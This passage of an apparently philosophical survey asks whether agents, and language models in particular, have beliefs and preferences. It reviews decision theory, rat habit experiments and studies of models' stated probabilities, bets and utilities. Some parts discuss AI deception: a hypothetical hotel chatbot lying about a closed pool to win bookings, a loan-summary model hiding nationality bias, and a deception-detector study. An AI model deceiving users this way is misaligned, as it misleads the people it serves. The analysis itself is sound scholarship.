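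In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) show that Invariance conflicts with the standard form of Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used. That form gives every certainty a desirability of 0, so once Ana is certain that she will visit, the desirability of her visiting must be 0, whatever it was before. But this doesn't save the version in the example, because Stefánsson and Bradley refute every version with only two levels of goodness without assuming Invariance.

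Opponents of Hume have other possible replies to Lewis's result. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, prove a stronger form of the result, but argue that these opponents could adopt a version of causal decision theory, say that the result applies only to impossibly ideal agents, or deny that decision theory can express their view. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, suggest that what is good may depend partly on the agent's own state of mind. If so, "a visit would be good" can express a different proposition after the agent learns something, but Lewis's argument requires the proposition to stay the same.

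The most natural answer is that goodness comes in degrees. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) argues that neither side needs to accept Desire as Belief. A rational person should want something as much as she *expects* it to be good. If Ana thinks that a visit has a 0.6 chance of doing 10 units of good and a 0.4 chance of doing 5, she should want it to degree 8. Broome points out that this view is consistent with decision theory and that followers of Hume can accept it too.

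Lewis's result rules out one simple way of replacing desires with beliefs, but it doesn't show that judgements of value explain nothing. If Ana's desires always match the good she expects, we can't tell from her choices whether she wants to visit because she thinks it good or thinks it good because she wants to. Once we know her preferences, we can predict her choice without knowing her judgement, but we may need the judgement to explain why she has those preferences, unless Hume's followers are right that a more basic desire always explains them.

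### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

Ana may reach for her umbrella each morning out of habit, without any thought of rain. Psychologists can test whether an animal is acting for the sake of a result or out of habit. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, some of the rats then ate pellets and received an injection that made them ill, until they lost their taste for the pellets. Other rats got the pellets and injections at separate times and still liked the pellets. When all the rats were given the lever again, this time without pellets, those that had lost their taste for them pressed less than the others.

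No pellets came, so the rats could not have pressed less just because each press now brought something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets were no longer worth having. This is much like acting on a belief and a desire.

Longer training changes the result. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. After the illness, the first group pressed the lever less. The second group would have refused to eat the pellets, but kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked them. The usual explanation is that each reward strengthens a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. This link doesn't involve the pellet, so it survives when the rat stops wanting pellets.

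An animal may also keep pressing because it doesn't yet know that the food has lost its value. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats and tested some when they were no longer hungry. These rats pressed as much as hungry ones, unless they had previously eaten the pellets while well fed. Apparently they had to discover that the pellets were less attractive on a full stomach. After long training, this experience at first made no difference, but when a final experiment gave rats more of it, even the overtrained ones pressed less. Long training therefore makes pressing less sensitive to the food's value, but not always completely insensitive.

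Before the illness, both of Adams's groups pressed the lever for pellets they liked. An observer could have attributed the same belief and desire to both groups, and would then have predicted the wrong behaviour for one of them after the illness. Saying that the overtrained rats had come to want to press the lever for its own sake would add a desire only to fit the pressing, just as Dennett invented beliefs for his lectern.

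Whether we need habit as a separate notion depends on what "preference" means. If it means whatever an agent would choose, as Thoma proposes, the overtrained rats prefer pressing to not pressing, and decision theory can describe them without mentioning habit. But then we can't infer from this preference that they want the food. If a preference is a mental ranking, as it is for Ramsey's followers and most interpretationists, some behaviour doesn't come from preferences, and we need habit to explain it. Ana's neighbour could apply the psychologists' test by watching what she does the morning after her umbrella has torn from end to end. If she knows it is torn and still picks it up, her taking it on other days is poor evidence that she expects rain or minds getting wet.

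## Do language models act as if they had beliefs and preferences?

Psychologists tested what their rats were acting on by making the food unattractive and watching what the rats did next. Researchers now run comparable tests on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. These tests avoid one of Ramsey's difficulties. Asking Ana how likely rain is may affect whether she takes her umbrella, but a model normally starts each conversation with no record of the others. A researcher can therefore ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another without either question affecting the answer to the other.

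### Does the stated probability explain the decision?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probability a model states could be the degree of belief it acts on. In one conversation, the model reads a patient's record and states how likely it is that the patient has heart disease. In another, it reads the same record and either diagnoses the disease, rules it out or declines to decide. If the stated probability is the degree of belief the model acts on, its answers should meet two conditions.

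*Sufficiency* requires the stated probability to contain all the information the model has about whether the patient is ill. Suppose the model gives 100 patients the same probability, 30 per cent, but diagnoses heart disease in 20 of them. Those 20 should be ill no more often than the other 80. If 15 of the 20 are ill, but only 15 of the other 80, the diagnoses contained information that the stated probability left out.

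Monotonicity means that as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. To avoid assuming which actions those are, the researchers look for any way of scoring the three actions that would make the average score rise steadily with the stated probability.

Neither condition depends on how bad a missed illness is compared with a false alarm, even though the neighbour couldn't infer Ana's degree of belief in rain without knowing how much she minds carrying an umbrella. This is because, however bad each error is, an agent that weighs them by its degrees of belief will treat two patients alike if it is equally confident that each is ill. If it chooses partly at random, it may still diagnose one and not the other, but that random difference carries no information about who is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that nothing more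 can be tested without assumptions about utility, because whenever both conditions hold, the data fit some roughly rational agent whose degrees of belief are the stated probabilities.

The proof assumes that utility depends only on the action and whether the patient is ill. If utility could also depend on every other detail in the record, we could explain any pattern of diagnoses by saying that the model prefers to diagnose exactly those patients, just as we can explain any behaviour with a trivial reward function.

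Because the test does without utilities, a model that halved every probability before stating it would still pass. Halving doesn't change which patients get the same probability or which of two patients gets the higher one. The test can therefore show that stated probabilities summarise what guides a model's decisions, but not that "30 per cent" stands for a degree of belief of 0.3. Yamin and colleagues add that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

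The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases of each. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and illness. To measure how badly it failed, they predicted who was ill first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by about 15 per cent on average for Llama, but by 5 or 6 per cent for the others. Choices clearly rose with the stated probability in nine combinations and clearly violated monotonicity in only one, Llama on fever. So the stronger models' stated probabilities leave out something that affects their decisions, but not much.

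### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, don't identify a model's degree of belief with any single answer. They treat it as a hidden number that all of the model's answers reflect imperfectly. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a particular player in a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out one another's secret roles, is a werewolf
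- whether one version of a social-science experiment produced a higher average result than another.

Three of the questions ask how likely this is, and thirteen ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

If a hidden number could affect the answers in any way, a single number could encode any set of answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore required that a higher number always make a "yes" decision more likely, and that a model's stated probability equal the hidden number on average. They fitted these relationships on some of the cases. For new cases, they estimated the hidden number from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then estimated it from the decisions and predicted the probability answers.

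The predictions were scored by how often they put two cases in the right order, using pairs that the model had answered differently. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were right 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing more complicated relationships, made no noticeable difference.

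This doesn't yet show that the hidden number works like a degree of belief. A vague impression of how ill each patient looks could put the patients in the same order. A stricter test comes from questions that present the same decision in three ways:

| What the model reads | When it should say yes |
|---|---|
| Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent | *p* ≥ 1/3 |
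| Missing a case costs twice as much as an unnecessary screening | 2*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 1/3 |
| A bet gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not | 2*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* > 1/3 |

Other versions put the threshold at 20, 10 and 5 per cent. For each set of payoffs, an agent that maximises expected utility should switch from no to yes at the same degree of belief in all three wordings. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder show in detail, came closest to the correct thresholds, and the wording made little difference to its answers. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion rather than a mistake.

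For the most capable models, the method could also predict answers to a kind of question, or in a subject area, that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Using only the one probability that such a model stated as a number, they kept over 90 per cent of the predictive performance they got from using all its other answers. It seems, then, that one can usually just ask these models for their probabilities.

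These results are about belief, not preference, because the researchers supply the utilities in their instructions, much as the tennis researchers assumed that players want to win. If a model adopts the stated payoffs, its decisions reveal its degrees of belief, but not what it would prefer if nobody had told it what counts as a gain.

Each question also told the model to reason in writing before answering. A capable model could therefore estimate a probability in its written reasoning and apply the rule it had just read. That is a good way to act on a degree of belief, but the model may not have had that degree of belief before it started writing. Smolin and Wilder investigated this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each area, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half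 of the variation in a model's answers about the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. An observer may therefore infer different degrees of belief from different conversations with the same model about the same patient, so it is unclear whether the belief would belong to the model or to the conversation.

### How bad is a missed illness?

Researchers have to know a model's degrees of belief to infer its preferences from its diagnoses. Suppose a model starts diagnosing an illness when its stated probability reaches 0.2. If that is its degree of belief, the two mistakes are equally bad on average at that point, so 0.2 × (badness of a missed illness) = 0.8 × (badness of a false alarm), and the model treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. But if its degree of belief is 0.1, half of what it states, the equation becomes 0.1 × (badness of a missed illness)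 = 0.9 × (badness of a false alarm), and the model treats a missed illness as nine times as bad.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, took the stated probabilities as the models' degrees of belief and looked for the penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and declining to decide that best fit the decisions. They used the same four models and four illnesses as in the sufficiency tests. The estimated penalties hardly changed when they added random errors to the probabilities. This suggests that random noise matters little, but it can't rule out a systematic distortion, such as halving every probability.

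The inferred costs, together with the stated probabilities, correctly predicted 61 to 82 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. The costs the models reported using predicted only 24 to 60 per cent. Some of the agreement with the inferred costs was easy to achieve, however, because in several cases a model almost always declined to decide, and a very low cost of declining is enough to reproduce that behaviour.

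The researchers then tried to change beliefs and preferences separately. When they told a model which costs to use, the inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, though often too little or too far. They could predict how much this would improve its decisions by changing the costs and keeping its old probabilities. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56 if they assumed that the model had fully adopted the new costs, and 0.91 if they used the costs that fitted its new decisions. (The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had already used those decisions to estimate the costs.)

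Telling the models the true probability of illness appeared to change their preferences as well as their beliefs. In decision theory, a weather forecast should change how strongly Ana believes it will rain, but not how much she minds getting wet. Predictions that assumed only the models' beliefs had changed correlated at −0.26 with what happened. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers let the inferred preferences change too, since the models now acted as if declining to decide was worse than before.

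Yamin and colleagues conclude that the prompt changed the models' preferences as well as their beliefs. But the models might instead judge each action by the worst case in a range of probabilities. This would give them a good reason to decline, and an exact figure would remove that reason without changing their preferences. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, because it represents a model's belief by a single number from the start.

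### Betting against a stated opinion

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found a much larger gap between what models say and what they do. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about future events and measured how confident each model was. They then gave each model a prediction market's probability for each event and asked it to bet. If a model's degree of belief that an event will happen is 0.6 and the market probability is 0.4, the model should bet that the event will happen.

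No model bet in line with its stated opinion more than 79 per cent of the time in any version of the experiment, and the GPT models usually bet against theirs. The bets weren't random, since their direction stayed much the same when the researchers changed the utility function that the models were supposed to maximise. Most of the models also understood the task. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed perfect bets in a practice run with a fair coin.

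The models saw the market's figure only when they came to bet, so this experiment does suffer from the interference that worried Ramsey. A sensible forecaster who learns that the market's figure is 0.4 may lower her estimate from 0.6 to 0.5. That would explain a smaller bet, but not a bet on the wrong side, because 0.5 is still above 0.4. Some models may instead have bet on whichever outcome they thought more likely and ignored the market's figure. A model that put the probability at 0.6 when the market's figure was 0.8 would then bet that the event will happen, although betting against it would be better. The practice run couldn't have revealed this mistake, because the two sides of a fair coin are equally likely.

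In another experiment, models could look up the answer to a quiz question if they were unsure of it. They tended to do this more when they were less confident, but for some models confidence and lookups were almost unrelated. Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong, and the models sometimes gave up answers they were confident of and defended ones they weren't. A model is well *calibrated* if, for example, about 80 per cent of the things it calls 80 per cent likely are true. Good calibration was a poor guide to whether a model would act on its confidence.

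Pal and colleagues suggest two explanations and think both are partly right. The usual ways of measuring confidence may miss whatever the models act on, or the models may have no fixed confidence to measure. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the problem is smaller in newer and more capable models, at least for one-off decisions with clear payoffs. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models keep answering when mistakes are heavily penalised, even though their stated confidence is informative. For example, if a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses nine, an agent should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent confident. A model that answers when it states lower confidence could have scored better by following its own stated confidence.

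### Do models obey the laws of probability?

Models often give inconsistent probabilities when asked about related events in separate conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities of alternatives may not add up to 1, that a narrower claim may get a higher probability than a broader one that includes it, and that two descriptions of the same event may get different probabilities. The stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation, possibly because they can see their earlier answers and make later ones fit. Doing this takes some skill but doesn't require a stable opinion.

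Yamin and colleagues tested another consequence of the laws of probability. If a model rates a patient as equally likely to be over or under 60, and gives a probability of illness of 0.4 in one case and 0.2 in the other, it should give 0.3 when it isn't told the patient's age. The models generally departed from this rule much more than a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities did. The models that did best on sufficiency and monotonicity weren't always the best on this test. An agent can evidently be guided by its degrees of belief even if they break the laws of probability, as Ramsey assumed.

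The evidence on learning is also mixed. In 2025, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger and more capable models came closer to conditionalising on new evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that, without written reasoning, models did not conditionalise accurately even where a simple formula gives the right answer. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of having a model take in evidence. With some, the model conditionalised almost exactly, while with others it seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often produced better results on the task.

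An agent that conditionalises correctly can still make bad decisions if its starting probabilities are wrong. Suppose Ana wrongly thinks that dark clouds are as common before dry weather as before rain. Conditionalising on dark clouds will leave her opinion about rain unchanged, and she would do better to follow the rule of taking an umbrella whenever she sees them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities misrepresent the world.

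A model's degrees of belief can also be wrong without being incoherent. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models overestimate how likely they are to succeed at a task, although most predict better than chance which tasks they will succeed at. An interpretationist can easily accept this sort of error, because it is systematic and leaves the rest of the pattern of behaviour intact.

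### Working out what an agent knows from its choices

In the experiments on diagnosis and betting, researchers could ask the language model for a probability. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under certain conditions, an observer can calculate a model of the world from an agent's choices alone.

Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time. The observer gives the agent two goals, and the agent must choose between them with its first move. It can try to have the door open *at most* k times in 100 pulls, or *more than* k times. An agent that is good at achieving goals will choose whichever is more likely. It will choose "more than" if k is 50 and "at most" if k is 90. It will switch at about 70, and from this the observer can infer how often the lever works. By repeating this for every action in every situation, the observer can work out the probabilities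 of all their results.

As in Ramsey's method, the observer looks for the point at which the agent switches from one option to the other. But here the observer doesn't have to discover the agent's utilities, because he or she sets the goals and the agent cares only about reaching them.

The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of situations, that the agent can fully observe them and get from any one to any other, and that the effects of actions never change. The agent must also be able to pursue a large class of goals, each a sequence of smaller goals, and its chance of achieving any of them must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. The more steps the goals can have and the less often the agent fails, the more accurate the calculation is guaranteed to be. There is no such guarantee for agents that only pursue goals one step away.

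These assumptions limit what the theorem implies about belief. It lets an observer recover the *true* probabilities, because an agent that was badly wrong about the lever would fail at some of the goals. The observer therefore learns what a competent agent gets right, but we often attribute beliefs to people to explain their mistakes. The theorem also doesn't depend on how the agent produces its choices, so it would hold for a gigantic version of Block's machine that looked up the best action for every goal. It doesn't directly apply to a language model that reads a patient's record or a question about next year's election, because the model doesn't have all the relevant information.

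### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known study of models' preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which the model would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. They then fitted utilities to the answers, allowing for some randomness by giving each outcome an average utility and a spread around it. The further apart two averages are compared with the spreads, the more reliably the model should choose the outcome with the higher average.

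This worked better for larger models. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. The utility these models assigned to a gamble was also close to the average utility of its possible results, even when the probabilities were not given. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to an average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning, as Jeffrey's formula for desirability requires.

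Mazeika and colleagues then calculated how much of one good a model would trade for another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

It isn't obvious which answer to believe. The researchers derived the exchange rates from curves fitted to many hypothetical choices, which had no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities predict answers to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many options, but it leaves many answers unexplained, and these choices were hypothetical too.

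In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that Mazeika and colleagues overstated how coherent the models are. They took 100 of the outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between every version and 30 other outcomes. As the versions improve, a model should never become less likely to choose them. For example, if it prefers a month's free travel to a concert ticket, it should also prefer a year's free travel to the ticket.

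On average, models met this requirement in only 59.5 per cent of comparisons. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, met it in 80.1 per cent. The test is strict, since a single dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure, and most models did respond to the improvements overall. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to choose directly between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time, so the failures probably weren't due to an inability to tell neighbouring versions apart. The models could rank a year's travel above a month's, but this ranking didn't always carry over to choices between travel and something else.

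This helps explain why the two studies disagree. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 will usually differ a lot in value, so even a rough ranking will rarely produce circular preferences. Improving one outcome a little at a time reveals smaller inconsistencies. The results are consistent with a language model that has fairly clear preferences between very different outcomes and no settled preference between many that are closer in value.

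Ajayi and colleagues also found no sign that coherence increases with model size. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3 per cent and the full-size GPT-5.4 only 58.6. They caution that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, in one case from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7. Models were most consistent about life and species, and least consistent about religion and personal freedom, on which people also disagree a great deal.

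### Testing beliefs and preferences together

Savage's theorem requires an agent to rank every possible act, which is as impractical for a language model as it is for Ana. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using theorems that apply to a finite list of answers instead. Each theorem gives the exact conditions under which the answers fit some set of probabilities, some utility function, or both. A model whose answers meet those conditions has therefore met every requirement that this standard of rationality imposes on those answers.

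Andrews applies de Finetti's theorem to a model's probabilities by measuring how much Ramsey's cunning bettor could be sure of winning for each pound staked. A model that gave both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 would score 10p, and a coherent model would score zero.

A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat can be used to test whether purchases at different prices reflect consistent preferences. Andrews reports that in 2023 other researchers applied it to GPT-3.5 and found its choices almost perfectly consistent, more so than people's in similar experiments. But the researchers only had GPT-3.5 choose between two goods at a limited number of prices, which left few opportunities for inconsistent choices.

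A third theorem, which the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015, tests beliefs and preferences together. The agent divides a budget between tickets that pay out in different circumstances. Suppose tickets for rain and for dry weather cost the same, and a model buys more for rain. If each extra pound is worth no more to it than the last, it must think rain at least as likely as dry weather. On another occasion, rain tickets are cheaper, but the model buys more for dry weather, which implies that it thinks dry weather is more likely. Either purchase would be reasonable by itself, but no single set of degrees of belief, combined with a utility function of this kind, fits both.

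When Andrews surveyed the field in August 2026, nobody seemed to have run this test on a language model. It would usefully add to the existing experiments, because it doesn't rely on stated probabilities or preferences. But passing it would only show that at least one combination of degrees of belief and utilities fits the model's choices. The test also assumes that a pound is worth the same to the model in every circumstance. Echenique and Saito have a version without this assumption, but many different degrees of belief could still fit the choices of a model that passed it, for the same reason that Mr Smith's bets don't reveal what he thinks of his wife's chances.

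## Do language models have beliefs if they act as though they do?

Suppose Ana asks a hotel's chatbot, a language model, whether the pool is open. The hotel's written instructions to the chatbot mention that the pool is closed for repairs and tell it to encourage bookings. The chatbot answers that the pool is open, and Ana books a room. On a common definition, to lie is to state something one believes to be false, so the chatbot lied only if it has beliefs. Capable models often act roughly as if they had degrees of belief, but philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for them to have beliefs.

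### Taking behaviour at face value

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin 2026) summarises an interpretationist account of what ChatGPT wants, published in 2025 by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this account, the beliefs and desires attributed to a chatbot should be simple enough to work with and should accurately predict a wide range of its behaviour. Goldstein and Lederman propose that a chatbot wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals its prompt gives it.

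The hotel's instructions give the chatbot a goal that conflicts with honesty, so an interpreter has to look at its other answers. If it reports prices and breakfast times correctly and misstates only facts that would put guests off, the best interpretation is probably that it believes the pool is closed and lied because it wants the booking. If it gets the breakfast times wrong too, it more likely overlooked the line about repairs.

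*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) uses William Child's distinction between two kinds of interpretationism. On the *pure* kind, anything that can be interpreted as having certain beliefs has them. The *supplemented* kind adds further conditions, such as the requirement that excludes Dennett's lectern. Someone troubled by Block's machine could add another.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these views to *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a routine for making plans. In 2023 Park and colleagues put several such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each had a file of English sentences recording its observations and goals, which the language model used to plan its day. One agent's goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked them what they would like to do, and used their suggestions. It would be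 hard to say what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable form of interpretationism implies that language agents have beliefs and desires. They acknowledge that some other theories don't imply this. Eric Schwitzgebel, for example, holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so on his view an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer.

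Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from everyday observations rather than a theory of belief. One such observation is that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They argue that nothing could do this without many other mental capacities, and conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans.

They also criticise two popular arguments against this conclusion. One is that a language model is *just* a program for continuing text. But Michael Jordan is a basketball player and not just a basketball player, and a model could likewise continue text and have beliefs. The other argument is based on the models' strange mistakes. Small children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no minds.

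Both replies are good, but they don't establish the first step. A sceptic will say that we observe only the word "Paris" on a screen, and that "it understood the question" is already an interpretation. Similarly, the neighbour saw Ana's arm rise and interpreted this as her choosing an umbrella. Cappelen and Dever defend treating understanding as observable. If they are right, we can ask whether the hotel's chatbot lied or made an honest mistake, as we would with a receptionist.

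### Looking for the belief inside

Goldstein and Levinstein claim in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models have internal representations, but leave open whether the models have dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts some fact from the model's internal activity, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, so the model's activity carried information about the board. A model might carry information that it never uses, but they also cite experiments in which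 changing a model's internal states changed its output.

The evidence about action is weaker. A model has beliefs and desires only if its outputs are stable enough to be best explained by its pursuing goals. Goldstein and Levinstein find that the behaviour of models in games is suggestive evidence of this, but not decisive.

Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four standards that an internal state must meet to count as a belief, which Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, set out. Applied to a state that supposedly represents the pool as closed, they are roughly these:

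- *Accuracy*: states of this kind are usually right.
- *Coherence*: it fits with the model's other states, such as one that represents swimming as impossible today.
- *Uniformity*: the model represents facts about trains and presidents in the same way.
- *Use*: the state helps to produce what the model says and does.

Researchers have looked for such states by training probes to tell true statements from false ones. An early probe, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not", so it wasn't detecting truth. Later researchers did better by combining two patterns of activity, one that tracks truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. According to Friedman and Duede, there is some evidence that the states researchers have found meet the standards of accuracy and uniformity, but no consensus that models have beliefs.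 Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence unclear on whether these states meet the standard of use.

If belief requires such a state, the chatbot lied to Ana only if, when it answered her, it was in a state that represented the pool as closed and that normally guides what it says. Its other answers are then evidence about whether it lied, but not proof either way.

### Did the chatbot state anything?

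Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that chatbots don't state anything. They claim that a language model's words have literal meaning only if the model produces them with certain kinds of intentions, and that it isn't plausible that language models have such intentions. If they're right, "the pool is open" on Ana's screen had no literal meaning, so it was neither a lie nor false, even though it misled her.

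An interpretationist will reject the second premise if the best interpretation of the chatbot includes the relevant intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that even new text from a model could inherit its meaning from the human writing it learned from, much as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. This explanation is harder to defend when a model uses a name to refer to something that nobody has referred to before. They think that if interpretationism is true, such cases are evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

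Other philosophers reject the first premise. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that chatbots may well lack the intentions people have when they communicate, but argues that their words still have meaning. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that chatbots' outputs can be true or false because of what the systems' designers intended.

This seems right, since a departure board that shows the wrong platform displays something false, although it has no intentions and nobody would say it is lying. So even if the chatbot's answer was meaningful and false, we still need to know whether the chatbot believed it.

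### Unknown goals and nothing but talk

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt Dennett's view of belief and explain why it is hard to apply to chatbots. We can usually assume what an animal wants, because most of what it does helps it feed, flee, fight or mate. When a hungry dog noses at a cupboard, we can infer that it thinks there is food inside.

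Nobody knows which desires to assume a language model has. Smith and colleagues compare saying that it wants to do whatever its training rewarded to saying that animals want to maximise their genetic fitness. Fitness may explain how animals came to have their desires, but animals don't think about it. The chatbot's answer to Ana therefore fits at least two interpretations. It may believe that the pool is closed and want the booking, or it may believe that the pool is open and want to be honest. The neighbour had the same problem with Ana's umbrella, but he could at least assume that most people dislike getting wet. Experimenters can avoid the problem by telling a model what counts as a gain, but not when they suspect that it has goals of its own.

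The other difficulty is that a chatbot does almost nothing but talk. If Ana says it won't rain but packs her umbrella, her neighbour will judge what she believes by the umbrella rather than by what she said. If the chatbot tells Ana that the pool is open and tells another guest that it is closed, we have two statements and no action to help us choose between them. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that can also use software. If the chatbot also managed the hotel's diary, and cancelled the day's swimming lessons while telling Ana that the pool was open, we would have much better evidence of what it believed.

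A model's apparent beliefs also change easily with its prompt. Researchers who want examples of lying often put a model in a story that encourages it to deceive someone. It may then be lying, playing a character as instructed, or answering sincerely because the story has changed what it believes. Smith and colleagues think it is often unclear which is happening.

An agent can behave in clearly misleading ways without trying to mislead. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then run out to play. It may only have learned that whining opens doors, with no idea what its owner believes. One test is whether it gives up when the owner is obviously sceptical. Smith and colleagues raise the same question about a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but penalised summaries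 that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It could have been planning to hide its reasons, or have just picked up a habit of writing critically about certain people.

We could test the hotel's chatbot similarly by having guests ask about the pool after they have paid and can no longer cancel. If it tells these guests the truth, its answer to Ana was probably meant to win her booking. If it tells everyone that the pool is open, it may be repeating what hotel advertisements usually say.

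### Who would the believer be?

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers avoids some of these disputes by arguing that language models have *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. As *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains, he defines quasi-belief exactly as interpretationists define belief, but offers this only as the definition of a new term. He can then say that the chatbot quasi-believed that the pool was closed, and so perhaps quasi-lied, without deciding whether it really believed anything.

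He still has to say what has the quasi-beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin discuss these candidates:

| Candidate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The trained network | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| A computer running the network | One conversation can pass through several computers, and one computer can handle many conversations |
| The network as it runs in a single conversation | Its character can change partway through |
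| The whole conversation, even if another network takes over | The new network doesn't inherit the old one's internal states |
| A persona, meaning a stable character that the network adopts | A conversation can contain several, and the same one can appear in many unconnected conversations |

Suppose the chatbot tells Ana that the pool is open and tells Ben that it is closed. If the trained network is what holds the beliefs, it has contradicted itself and may well have lied to one of them. If each conversation has its own believer, both believers may have been sincere, and the one talking to Ana might have overlooked the line about repairs.

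Chalmers favours the whole conversation. Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the unchanging network last through a conversation, so the lasting partner we seem to talk to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a network also keeps the results of its earlier processing and draws on them for each new word. For example, researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. A state representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, which ended with "a starving rabbit". If another network had taken over after the words "His hunger", it would have received those words but not the "rabbit" state, and might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of network brings a new mind, even if the conversation continues.

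They also take personas seriously as candidates. In one experiment, researchers gradually led the model Qwen 3 32B away from its usual character as a helpful assistant until it said it was conscious. Beckmann and Butlin gave the same model a conversation of this kind and asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they slightly altered the stored results of processing its earlier replies, without changing any of the words, it called itself a "language model" every time. The experiment is small, but it suggests that the persona persisted partly through these stored results, not just through the transcript.

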